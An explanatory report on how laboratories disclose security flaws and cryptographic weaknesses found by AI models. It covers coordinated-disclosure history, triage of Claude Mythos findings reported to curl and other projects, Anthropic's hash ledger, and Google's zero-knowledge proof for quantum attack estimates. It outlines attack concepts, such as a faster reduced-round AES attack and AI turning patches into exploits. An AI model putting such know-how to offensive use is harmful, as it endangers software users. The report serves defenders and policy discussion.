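# Disclosing and Responding to AI Capabilities That Break Security Safeguards

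## Security findings by AI and how disclosure works

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a weakness in a computer system so that someone can repair it. Researchers and software companies have argued about how to do it since the 1990s, and for nearly all of that time humans found the weaknesses. AI laboratories now find them too. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the company's systems had found previously unknown flaws in other organisations' software. In 2026, AI models also found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption.

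When a model gets past a safeguard (anything that keeps unauthorised people or programs out, from a password check to a cipher), the laboratory has to decide who should know, in what order, and in how much detail. Telling nobody leaves the weakness open for the next person who finds it, but telling everybody at once alerts attackers before anyone has made a repair. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles such reports, reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else who needs to know. The handbook gives no formula for reaching that point, and calls disclosure a "wicked problem", one whose requirements are incomplete, contradictory and liable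 to change.

### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone get past a safeguard. For example, a program may have one if it never checks the length of the input that strangers send it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), the international standard, traces vulnerabilities to coding and configuration errors, design oversights, and insecure specifications. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. The Code Red worm, which spread by itself from computer to computer in 2001, contained one. Finders often attach a proof of concept to their reports, which demonstrates the flaw but may need much more work before an attacker can use it.

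A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, like the security updates a phone installs. *Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about it. In October 2020, Google researchers discovered several that attackers were already using. Laboratories use the term more loosely, for any flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about. An n-day is a flaw that already has a patch and a public description, though many users may not have installed the patch.

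The maintainer is the person or group that looks after a piece of software, often an unpaid volunteer. Daniel Stenberg, for example, maintains curl, a data transfer tool with "many billion installations" (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, is a neutral body that passes reports between finders and several affected parties. All these parties refer to a flaw by its number from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, so that they know they mean the same one. A CVE record is the published description that goes with the number. CVE-2023-24033, for instance, identifies one of four flaws in Exynos modems, chips that connect some phones to the mobile network.

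### Four kinds of finding

What a laboratory should do with a finding depends above all on who can repair the weakness and how long that takes.

A flaw in one program is the easy case because a single maintainer or company can repair it, so the laboratory can send them full details and wait for a fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, reported 1,927 flaws under a 90-day deadline between February 2015 and July 2025, and vendors fixed 1,629 of them within the 90 days (Project Zero, 2019, figures since updated by the team).

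However, many programs contain the same component, and many devices use the same chip. When products share a flaw, several companies have to fix it at once, and any company that publishes early exposes the others' customers. Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, took 216 days from report to publication, the longest of the ten exceptions that Project Zero lists to its deadlines. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with each party added and the longer the flaw is kept secret. The order in which parties are told matters most in these cases, and a coordinator is most useful.

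Nobody can patch a weakness in a mathematical method, so everyone who relies on the method has to move to another. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) describe a case from quantum computing research at Google. They estimate that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic curve cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the physical qubits (the basic hardware units) that earlier estimates required. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such computers. Google's own timeline for the move runs to 2029. The encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the US government in 2026 are also of this kind.

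A weakness in a type of identity check causes the same problem. If a model can pass a test meant to tell people from programs, every website that relies on the test needs a different one. A similar problem arose in hardware in 2008, when the chipmaker NXP went to court in the Netherlands over an article on the flaws of a chip used in many fare cards and door passes. *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* (Schneier, 2008) quotes with approval the judges' finding that the damage came from "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings". The ruling did not fix the cards already in use.

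A capability finding is evidence that a model can produce a class of attacks on demand, not just that it found a particular flaw. The finding still holds after maintainers patch every flaw the model has found, because the model can find more. The developer can restrict or withhold its own model, and several laboratories have promised to act once a model reaches a set level of ability, but no developer can control a rival's model that reaches that level a few months later.

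Channels for reporting AI capabilities that break security safeguards are limited. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, found that many researchers who discover flaws in AI systems report them to nobody, or to only one developer when the flaw affects several. They proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to route reports to everyone concerned. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot in which developers tell one another about significant risks and remedies, and acknowledges that best practice for this is unclear. Both approaches borrow from software security, where there is a fault to correct, but a model that is good at breaking into systems may have no such fault.

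### The argument over publishing

Full disclosure means publishing every detail of a security flaw to everyone at once, while no disclosure means keeping the flaw secret, perhaps for good. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder first tells those who can repair the flaw, then tells the public after an agreed or fixed time.

The security writer Bruce Schneier argued for full disclosure in his 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. A flaw hurts a vendor's customers much more than the vendor, he reasoned, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem, and anyone who wants it repaired has to make that problem worse. By his account, researchers first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that a flaw existed but held back the details, and companies called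 it "theoretical". Companies began to repair flaws only when researchers published everything. Publication also lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off a service, when attackers may already know the flaw.

Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, made the opposing case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), after a year of destructive worms. All five worms he named used flaws for which step-by-step instructions were already public, and some reused the published code down to the file names. Culp argued that administrators need the patch but don't need to know how to exploit the flaw, much as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Publication had not frightened users into acting either, as few had installed the vendors' patches for these flaws, even though some had been released a year earlier.

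Culp accepted a private report to the vendor, followed by a public notice of which products were affected and what users should do. Ranum (2007), in *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*, was more hostile to disclosure. He wrote that after more than ten years of publication, security had become more expensive without getting better, and the main result was a grey market in exploits. But he offered little evidence beyond his own impression that the rate of new vulnerabilities had stayed constant.

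Schneier and Culp were largely talking about different people. Schneier's evidence is that vendors made repairs once the details were out, while Culp's is that users left their machines unpatched and attackers copied what they read. Both can be right. If they are, it makes sense to keep the threat of publication, because it gets vendors to act, but to hold back the details until a patch exists.

Hard data on disclosure were scarce. The paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* reports no good empirical evidence that embarrassment makes vendors write safer software. It does cite one measurement in which the total number of exploits grows roughly as the square root of the time since disclosure. At that rate, half of the first year's exploits occur in the first three months, when many users have yet to install a patch. This is a reason to have the patch ready on the day of disclosure.

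### How the private report became the norm

In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish every vulnerability it received 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch existed (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). The policy made exceptions for active attacks, unusually serious or trivial threats, and flaws that required a change to an established standard. CERT/CC would still not publish exploit code. Shawn Hernan, who led the team, told reporters that the industry "is moving away from polar extremes" (ZDNet, 2000, *CERT to disclose software flaws*).

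CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rejects a wait shorter than 45 days because that deadline is already hard for a large organisation to meet. It also rejects keeping unpatched flaws secret, because finders who see no responsible way to publish tend to publish on their own to pressure the vendor. Schneier argues in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* that the custom of giving vendors a head start lasted partly because finders with a reputation for responsibility could win consulting work.

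Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) criticized companies for invoking "responsible" disclosure to delay repairs, sometimes for years, while criminals found the same flaws with the same tools. It proposed a limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely deployed software. By then, Google researchers had long let vendors choose the disclosure date. Project Zero found that over more than a decade of that practice, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team settled on a fixed 90-day deadline. Google (2015) extended the rule to the rest of the company, reasoning that advanced attackers often already know of a flaw in a prominent product by the time a defender finds it.

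The deadlines seem to have worked. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws Project Zero reported before the team published them, and one vendor was responding 40% faster than it had seven years before. Project Zero chose that vendor as an example, so the 95.5% figure is better evidence. Deadlines now vary more, and some are much shorter.

Coordinated disclosure used to be called "responsible disclosure". That name made it easy for each side to call the other irresponsible, since vendors objected when finders published before a patch was ready, and finders objected when vendors were slow to fix flaws. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* therefore recommends the more neutral "coordinated", but the term is still used inconsistently. Project Zero uses it for the older arrangement in which the vendor sets the disclosure date, and so treats its own deadlines as an alternative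 to coordinated disclosure. Most others count a private report with a deadline as coordinated disclosure.

The international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, first appeared in 2014. A second edition replaced it in 2018, and ISO/IEC's catalogue has listed that edition for revision since September 2025. The standard is written for vendors and covers how to receive reports and publish remedies. Its table of contents lists a "disclosure timeline" among the optional parts of a vendor's policy, and its introduction rules out a single, fixed process for every case, so Babbush and Neven go too far in describing it as an adoption of disclosure with strict deadlines. CERT/CC, Project Zero and ISO/IEC agree that a private report should come first and publication afterwards, but they do not agree on a number of days.

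According to CERT/CC, a typical case now goes through six phases. Someone discovers the flaw, then reports it to the vendor or a coordinator. The vendor checks the report and ranks it against others, then prepares and tests a remedy. The parties publish the flaw and the remedy together, and finally users install the remedy. The parties wait for the remedy before publishing because a warning without one can help attackers more than it helps anyone else.

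### Two assumptions that AI strains

These rules depend on findings being rare. Maintainers can examine each report carefully only if few arrive, and a private report protects users only until someone else finds the same flaw. Greig reports that Google's count of monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total of CVE disclosures had passed 100,000 by 18 November. Serious flaws also became more numerous. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's model Claude Mythos.

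As people find more flaws, rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same flaw, becomes more common. It happened before AI, and Google's 2010 case for deadlines rested on it. But people running the same model on the same code will tend to find the same flaws, and Stenberg lists such duplicates among curl's problems. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a rising rate of rediscovery. The company says older policies assumed that repairs moved at human speed and that rediscovery was unlikely, and that "neither assumption holds today."

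Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for the programming language Go, draws a more radical conclusion. Maintainers used to owe finders a prompt reply and public credit in return for scarce insight and confidentiality. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that neither the insight nor the confidentiality is worth much now that maintainers and attackers can run the same models, and that the hard part has become triage, sorting real flaws from false ones. In a footnote, he concedes that "anyone" can run these models only "sort of", and estimates that freely available models will catch up in one to three months. Not everyone would go that far. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed cannot replace a process that depends on people and trust. OpenAI's recent five-stage plan, described by Zorz (2026)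 in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

The rules also rest on the assumption that the finder's tool is not itself dangerous. Anyone who can run a model can use its skill at finding flaws, whereas a human researcher's skill stays with the researcher. A 2014 post to a security mailing list, *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, described an early form of the problem. It argued that when software has too many flaws for anyone to ever find them all, spreading better search tools amounts to "arming your adversary".

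A model can also turn published information into attacks. Project Zero defends publishing unpatched flaws partly by arguing that an attacker must do substantial further work to make a report usable, and that anyone capable of that work could have found a flaw of their own. That argument depends on the work staying difficult. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) relays an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can build working exploits from public clues alone, which makes an agreed period of secrecy less useful. Google's figures offer some support for this. Attackers exploited 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and Google's analysts attribute the rise to fast weaponisation rather than a surge in new zero-days. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches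 and announcements than to hunt for unknown flaws. If so, Valsorda dismisses confidentiality too quickly, since attackers still gain a good deal from what defenders publish.

A laboratory that reports every flaw its model finds and waits for every patch still has the model, and none of CERT/CC's six phases covers what to do about it.

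## Checking that a finding is real

Before a laboratory tells anyone about a finding, it has to know that the finding is real, and a model's output is not enough to establish that. In May 2026, the curl project received results from a Claude Mythos scan that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team investigated the list for several hours and confirmed one (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three of the other four were false positives, reports of a flaw where there is none.

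### The steps of triage

The first step is to reproduce the failure by running the program on the input described in the report. Anthropic's staff did this in early 2026 for flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, according to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. They worked in a virtual environment, a simulated computer sealed off from real ones, and focused on memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. Such bugs often crash the program, so a checker can see that something went wrong. People reporting flaws used to find it hard to write a reproducer, the script or input that triggers the problem. Stenberg writes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that this now takes "just a prompt or two".

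A failure that reproduces may already be known, so the checker looks for an existing fix or an earlier report. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* lists this step among the routine work on each finding. A model that produces thousands of findings can produce many duplicates, because one coding error can cause several different crashes. Three totals on Anthropic's public dashboard of its findings fell between October and November 2026, including the number of reports sent to maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

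*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a hostile review by the security company VulnCheck of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest models for security work. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's records in early September and 1,670 on 2 November, and takes the increase as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. That looks like a misreading, because Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. A finding that repeats an already known issue counts as withdrawn, and VulnCheck found 419 withdrawals, some of which had other causes. The duplicates are better evidence of poor sorting before the reports went out.

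The next question is whether an attacker could reach the flaw. If not, it is only a bug, and many AI-written reports fail this test. Stenberg complains that some depend on a sequence of options that no real application would use. Others describe a failure that happens every time, so any developer would notice it at once. Projects can answer much of this question in advance with a threat model, a statement of which attacks the software should withstand. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, tied each of its scans with Mythos 5 to the project's threat model. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports few false positives and says the threat models helped maintainers limit the findings to those in scope.

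The checker then rates severity, usually as low, medium, high or critical. Models tend to overrate it. In May 2026 Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that its model had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 1,587 of them (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. Human reporters misjudge severity too. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree about a rating.

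Finally, a person who knows the code confirms the result. In November 2026, curl received a report that wrongly identified correct code as vulnerable, and the replacement it proposed would have introduced the vulnerability it described. An automated system that applied the patch without this check would have made curl less safe.

### What a 94.2% confirmation rate measures

Six outside security firms do most of this work for Anthropic. They reproduce each issue, decide whether it is a real bug, rate it, and write the report for the maintainer. Anthropic published these totals for findings up to 2 November 2026:

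| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before any triage | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced. The firms had reviewed about one in six candidates. They confirmed 94.2% of those and rejected the other 367.

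The 94.2% counts every finding that a firm judged to be real. It includes flaws that somebody had already reported, and flaws that the maintainer will probably never fix because they fall outside the project's threat model or sit in code that attackers can't normally reach. The rate therefore shows how often the flaws Claude reports are real, but much less about whether those flaws are new, exploitable or urgent. Anthropic calls the figure "one proxy for impact" and warns that the firms sometimes make mistakes in both directions.

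The rate also can't be applied to the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes findings of high and critical severity, so the reviewed candidates are not a random sample. The figures therefore don't support an estimate that Claude found nearly 36,000 real flaws, which assumes the same rate for all candidates.

It also doesn't describe most of the reports that maintainers have received. Of the 5,087 reports sent, 3,225 (63%) went out without the firms' independent check, and the dashboard carries a warning that these may contain false positives. Anthropic's disclosure policy states that every report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has reviewed and confirmed. Anthropic's own staff may have looked at some of the 3,225, but the company publishes no separate accuracy rate for them.

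The curl project has supplied something close to one. In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to open-source projects that sign up. Curl joined, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, along with 23 ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that, of the 45, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as "just bugs". Three were not bugs, and one was the backwards finding.

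Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, including five (11%) that identified a vulnerability. This result is compatible with the 94.2%, although VulnCheck cites curl's early verdicts as a reason to doubt that figure. Many of curl's 36 bugs would probably have counted as valid under Anthropic's definition, which would put the batch not far below the firms' rate. Curl is also a hard test, because Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity and the project had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities. About 43% of the other reports curl received in 2026 were "just a bug", compared with 80% of these. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

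### Findings that run and findings that someone must read

A crash is easy to check because anyone can run the program and watch it fail. Some findings can't be run, so someone has to read the argument and decide whether it is correct. In July 2026 Anthropic published such a finding about the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher in which both parties share the same key.

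AES scrambles a message by applying the same operation repeatedly, and AES-128 does so in 10 rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has, and Mythos attacked a 7-round version. It built on a meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker saves time by looking values up in a huge stored table of intermediate results. At one stage of the earlier attack, the attacker had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Mythos devised a fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that stays the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, which cancels part of the gain, but Mythos also found other savings. The final attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones, depending on how one measures the running time.

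No test can show that the attack works, because the earlier work assumes that the attacker can have 2<sup>105</sup> messages of their choice (about 4 followed by 31 zeros) encrypted with the secret key. At that scale, even an 800-fold improvement doesn't threaten anyone's data, and the attack doesn't work against the full 10 rounds of the cipher.

Mythos found the attack in about a week, almost entirely on its own after a few short prompts, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the method was correct. Anthropic estimates that its researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the claim and preparing the paper. They were not cryptographers, and a specialist would presumably have been quicker. The company also consulted academics and published the model's reasoning at the key step so that others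 could examine it.

In the same research, Mythos also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of the Lightweight Encryption Algorithm (LEA), a cipher for low-power devices. The attack runs on an ordinary desktop computer. To check it, the researchers pick a random key, run the attack, and see whether it recovers the key within a few hours. Anthropic had spent less time on this attack and still had open questions, such as why some keys are harder to recover than others, but it was "much more confident" in the attack's correctness than in that of the AES result. The attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, also runs from start to finish, which made it easier to verify.

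Anthropic expects academic cryptography to face the same shortage of people to check findings that software security already has. The shortage may well be worse in cryptography, because most mathematical claims have no equivalent of the crash that confirms a software bug, and few people are qualified to read them. Disclosure is also difficult because the attacks that are easiest to verify, those that run, are also the most useful to an attacker.

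### What unchecked reports cost maintainers

Until early 2026 the main problem was false reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers used to get "mostly slop" from language models, and links to Stenberg's July 2025 complaint. Curl had a bug bounty, which pays people who report genuine flaws, and the prospect of money attracted reports from people who had not checked the AI's output.

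LWN, a news site for Linux and open-source developers, describes several defences that curl tried. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters did little good because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. In January 2026 curl received seven submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*, and it scrapped the bounty at the end of the month. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* records that the project also warned it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time. Yet Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good reports that people had written with AI's help, so a ban on AI would have deprived the project of real fixes.

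In March, maintainers of other projects told Axios that their inboxes were filling with AI-written reports that lacked specifics, some of them written by autonomous agents with no person involved (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026).

The quality of the reports then improved, but the workload kept growing. By April, between 15% and 16% of reports to curl were genuine vulnerabilities, and the number of reports had doubled again, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. In May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. Curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for part of the summer and delayed its next release by two weeks, as Stenberg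 announced in *Category Archives*.

Stenberg writes that by October false reports were "practically gone", and the team faced the harder problem of "high volume, high quality" reports. A maintainer can simply close a false report, but an accurate one creates work even when the flaw is trivial. Curl can't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because if the project refuses to give one a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and someone else will assign it.

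Because of the flood of reports, curl has required reporters since 26 October 2026 to judge a flaw's severity themselves and file anything low or medium as a public issue, where volunteers can help assess and fix it. Only high and critical flaws still go through HackerOne, a private reporting platform. Over the last few years, maintainers could quickly judge more than 90% of submissions to be below high severity, so most of the work can now happen in public. The change gives attackers slightly more time to study minor flaws, which Stenberg calls unfortunate but unavoidable. He would also like reporters to start with a short paragraph they wrote themselves, since AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines.

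In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to label findings that came from AI, to include a candidate patch when it has one, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large volumes of findings.

### Whether to wait for the check

The case for sending findings at once is that human review can't keep up. When Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October, it had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November it had almost 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed fewer than 400 more. Every flaw in that queue stays unfixed, and somebody else could find it. Stenberg accepts this point, and thinks other people with capable models would probably have reported curl's 45 findings separately if curl had not asked for them. Anthropic also limits who gets the raw output. Its *OSS Scanner* describes the service as an optional fast track for projects that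 can already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws.

The case for waiting is that an unreviewed report leaves the checking to the maintainer. VulnCheck criticizes OSS Scanner for this, and curl's experience supports the criticism. Stenberg had to turn the email into 45 separate issues, which he spread over several days to make this easier on the team. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. On 18 November, eleven of the bugs were still pending, and Stenberg said it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

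In a pilot, Microsoft and GitHub, which hosts software projects, took the slower route of checking findings before reporting them. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

Speed matters most for a serious flaw that comes with a working reproducer, since an attacker could use it now and a maintainer can confirm it quickly. It matters least for findings like curl's, where a few weeks' delay would have done users almost no harm. However, outside firms review the serious findings first, so a low-severity finding might wait a very long time. Sending it to the maintainers unreviewed is reasonable if they have agreed to do the checking, as curl's did, and can stop when they want to. Anthropic has not said how many of its 3,225 direct reports went to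 projects that had asked for them.

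## Proving a finding without revealing it

A finder who has confirmed a flaw can convince the maintainer by sending the full report in private. It is harder to convince everyone else while the details are still dangerous to publish. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described only a few in detail and acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify. They also urged companies to change how they install updates, which is a large request when companies must take some of the evidence on trust.

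Even a false report that someone can break a cryptocurrency's encryption could cause losses, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence as well as on encryption. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) treats unsupported estimates of this kind as a possible attack. But if researchers keep quiet about a real weakness, people who think the danger is far off may take a "wait-and-see" attitude.

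A finder in this position has three main options: show the details to trusted reviewers in confidence, publish a hash commitment, or publish a zero-knowledge proof.

### Trusted reviewers

The six security firms that check Claude's findings are trusted reviewers. They see each report in full, while the public sees only totals until the details are published. Anthropic hires the firms, so outsiders have to trust their independence as well as their skill. Each reviewer also increases the risk of a leak.

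Outsiders may not learn how the reviewers checked a finding. In July 2026 Anthropic thanked the designers of HAWK, the signature scheme that Mythos had attacked, for helping to verify the result. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had not said whether they read the proof, ran the attack code, or both. The designers' withdrawal of HAWK from the US standards process on 29 July was better evidence that the result was correct, because they had every reason to look for a mistake.

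Anthropic published the HAWK attack, so anyone who doubted the reviewers could run the code. Outsiders cannot do the same for the encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the US government. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that there was no public proof of these weaknesses in December 2026 and that the companies will not publish their methods.

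### Hash commitments

A hash commitment lets a finder show later that they already had a report on a certain date. It works in four steps:

1. The finder writes the report and adds a long random value to it.
2. The finder runs both through a hash function such as SHA-3, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint.
3. When the details are safe to release, the finder publishes the report and the random value.
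4. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the published one.

The finder can publish the report's fingerprint without giving the flaw away, because nobody can feasibly work out the text from the fingerprint. The finder also can't swap in a different report later, because it isn't feasible to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

The random value protects against guessing. Hash functions are public and always give the same result for the same input, so without it an attacker could write out every likely report ("buffer overflow in program X, file Y"), hash each one, and look for a match. This could be quick if the report is short or follows a template. With a 256-bit random value, the attacker would fail even after guessing the report word for word, because they would also have to guess the random value.

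Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes with their April announcement, covering flaws and exploits in web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries, a phone's lock screen and other targets. They promised to replace each hash with the document it was computed from within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

In May, Anthropic launched a public ledger of hashes for findings that it has reported or plans to report. By 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. Each entry is the SHA-3-512 hash of a structured document containing the project's name, the location and description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, and a separate hash of the proof of concept. The public sees only the hash and a date until Anthropic notifies the maintainer. Anthropic then adds the status and severity, and names the project and type of flaw when the disclosure window closes.

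Anthropic's list of what goes into each document does not include a random value. A full report probably doesn't need one, since nobody is likely to guess several paragraphs of technical description or the hash of a file they have never seen. But Anthropic leaves some fields empty when it lacks the information, and a sparse document is easier to guess. Adding a random value would take almost no effort.

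### What the ledger proves

A hash proves a date only if someone outside the company saw it on that date. The ledger gives a "Date committed" for every entry, but Anthropic takes this date from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. If an entry dated 3 June first appears in the ledger in August, outsiders can confirm once Anthropic reveals the report that the company had it by August, but not that it had it in June.

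Anthropic earlier said that it published each hash "immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated the finding, according to the copy of its description in ThreatCluster's *Disclosure ledger*. The current description promises less and is more candid, but it makes the dates less useful.

This would be easy to fix. Anthropic already publishes one hash covering the whole record with each update, but on its own website, where it could change the hash later. A copy in somebody else's archive would show that every entry in that update existed by the date of the copy. On 23 May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle already posted the headline figures from Anthropic's new dashboard (1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects) to a public security mailing list. If someone posted the hash there at each update, Anthropic could not backdate an entry without being caught.

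Even a well-dated hash doesn't show that a finding is real. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Outsiders can't judge a file until the finder reveals it, and the finder chooses which files to reveal. A dishonest finder could commit to hundreds of guesses, reveal the few that turned out to be right, and withdraw the rest. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. Anthropic never removes a hash, so outsiders can count the withdrawals, but they can't find out what an entry contained if it was withdrawn before the reveal.

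The 7,349 entries are not all separate flaws either, because they include the duplicates and withdrawals that VulnCheck counted, and if Anthropic edits the details of a finding, the new version gets its own hash and entry.

The ledger is more useful for holding Anthropic to its promises. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck examined it nearly three weeks after the launch. He found ten entries that had passed the company's 90-day deadline without a reveal, and several flaws whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's report. The ledger also omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only numbered flaw he had seen in the original Mythos announcement, although Anthropic's dashboard listed it by November. Garrity could not have checked any of this if Anthropic had published only a total.

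### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It lets outsiders check a claim while the details are still secret, which a hash commitment can't do. In March 2026, Google Quantum AI used one to support its lower estimate of the size of the quantum computer needed to break elliptic curve cryptography.

In elliptic curve cryptography, a private key is a secret number, and the public key is the point on a curve reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. Ordinary computers can't feasibly work backwards from the point to the number. A large quantum computer could, using Shor's algorithm, and most of the computation would be adding points on the curve. The computing resources the attack needs therefore depend on the circuit for point addition, which is the sequence of elementary operations the computer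 performs on its qubits.

Google's researchers had found two more efficient circuits for secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. They measured efficiency by the number of logical qubits, each of which consists of hundreds of physical qubits working together to correct errors, and the number of Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The full attack would need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates with one circuit, or 1,450 and 70 million with the other. The best earlier design for low gate counts needed about 200 million gates and 9 million physical qubits, while Google estimated that its attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits.

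The attack would take 18 to 23 minutes, but the machine could do half the work before the target key was known. The remaining 9 to 12 minutes are close to the 10 minutes Bitcoin takes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it was recorded. Nobody has built a quantum computer anywhere near this size.

The same team had published its full circuits for attacking RSA, another widely used system. This time it withheld its circuits, arguing that disclosure rules already allow long delays for flaws that are hard to fix. To support its numbers, it used SP1, software that runs a program on a secret input and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the answer, 5. The proof shows that the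 program got 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

In Google's case the secret input was the circuit, and anyone could read the program that checked it. The program:

- published a hash of the circuit, which also commits Google to that circuit
- generated 9,024 pairs of points to add, using the circuit's own contents as the seed for the random choices
- simulated the circuit on each pair and stopped if any answer was wrong
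- counted the qubits and gates and confirmed that they were within the published limits

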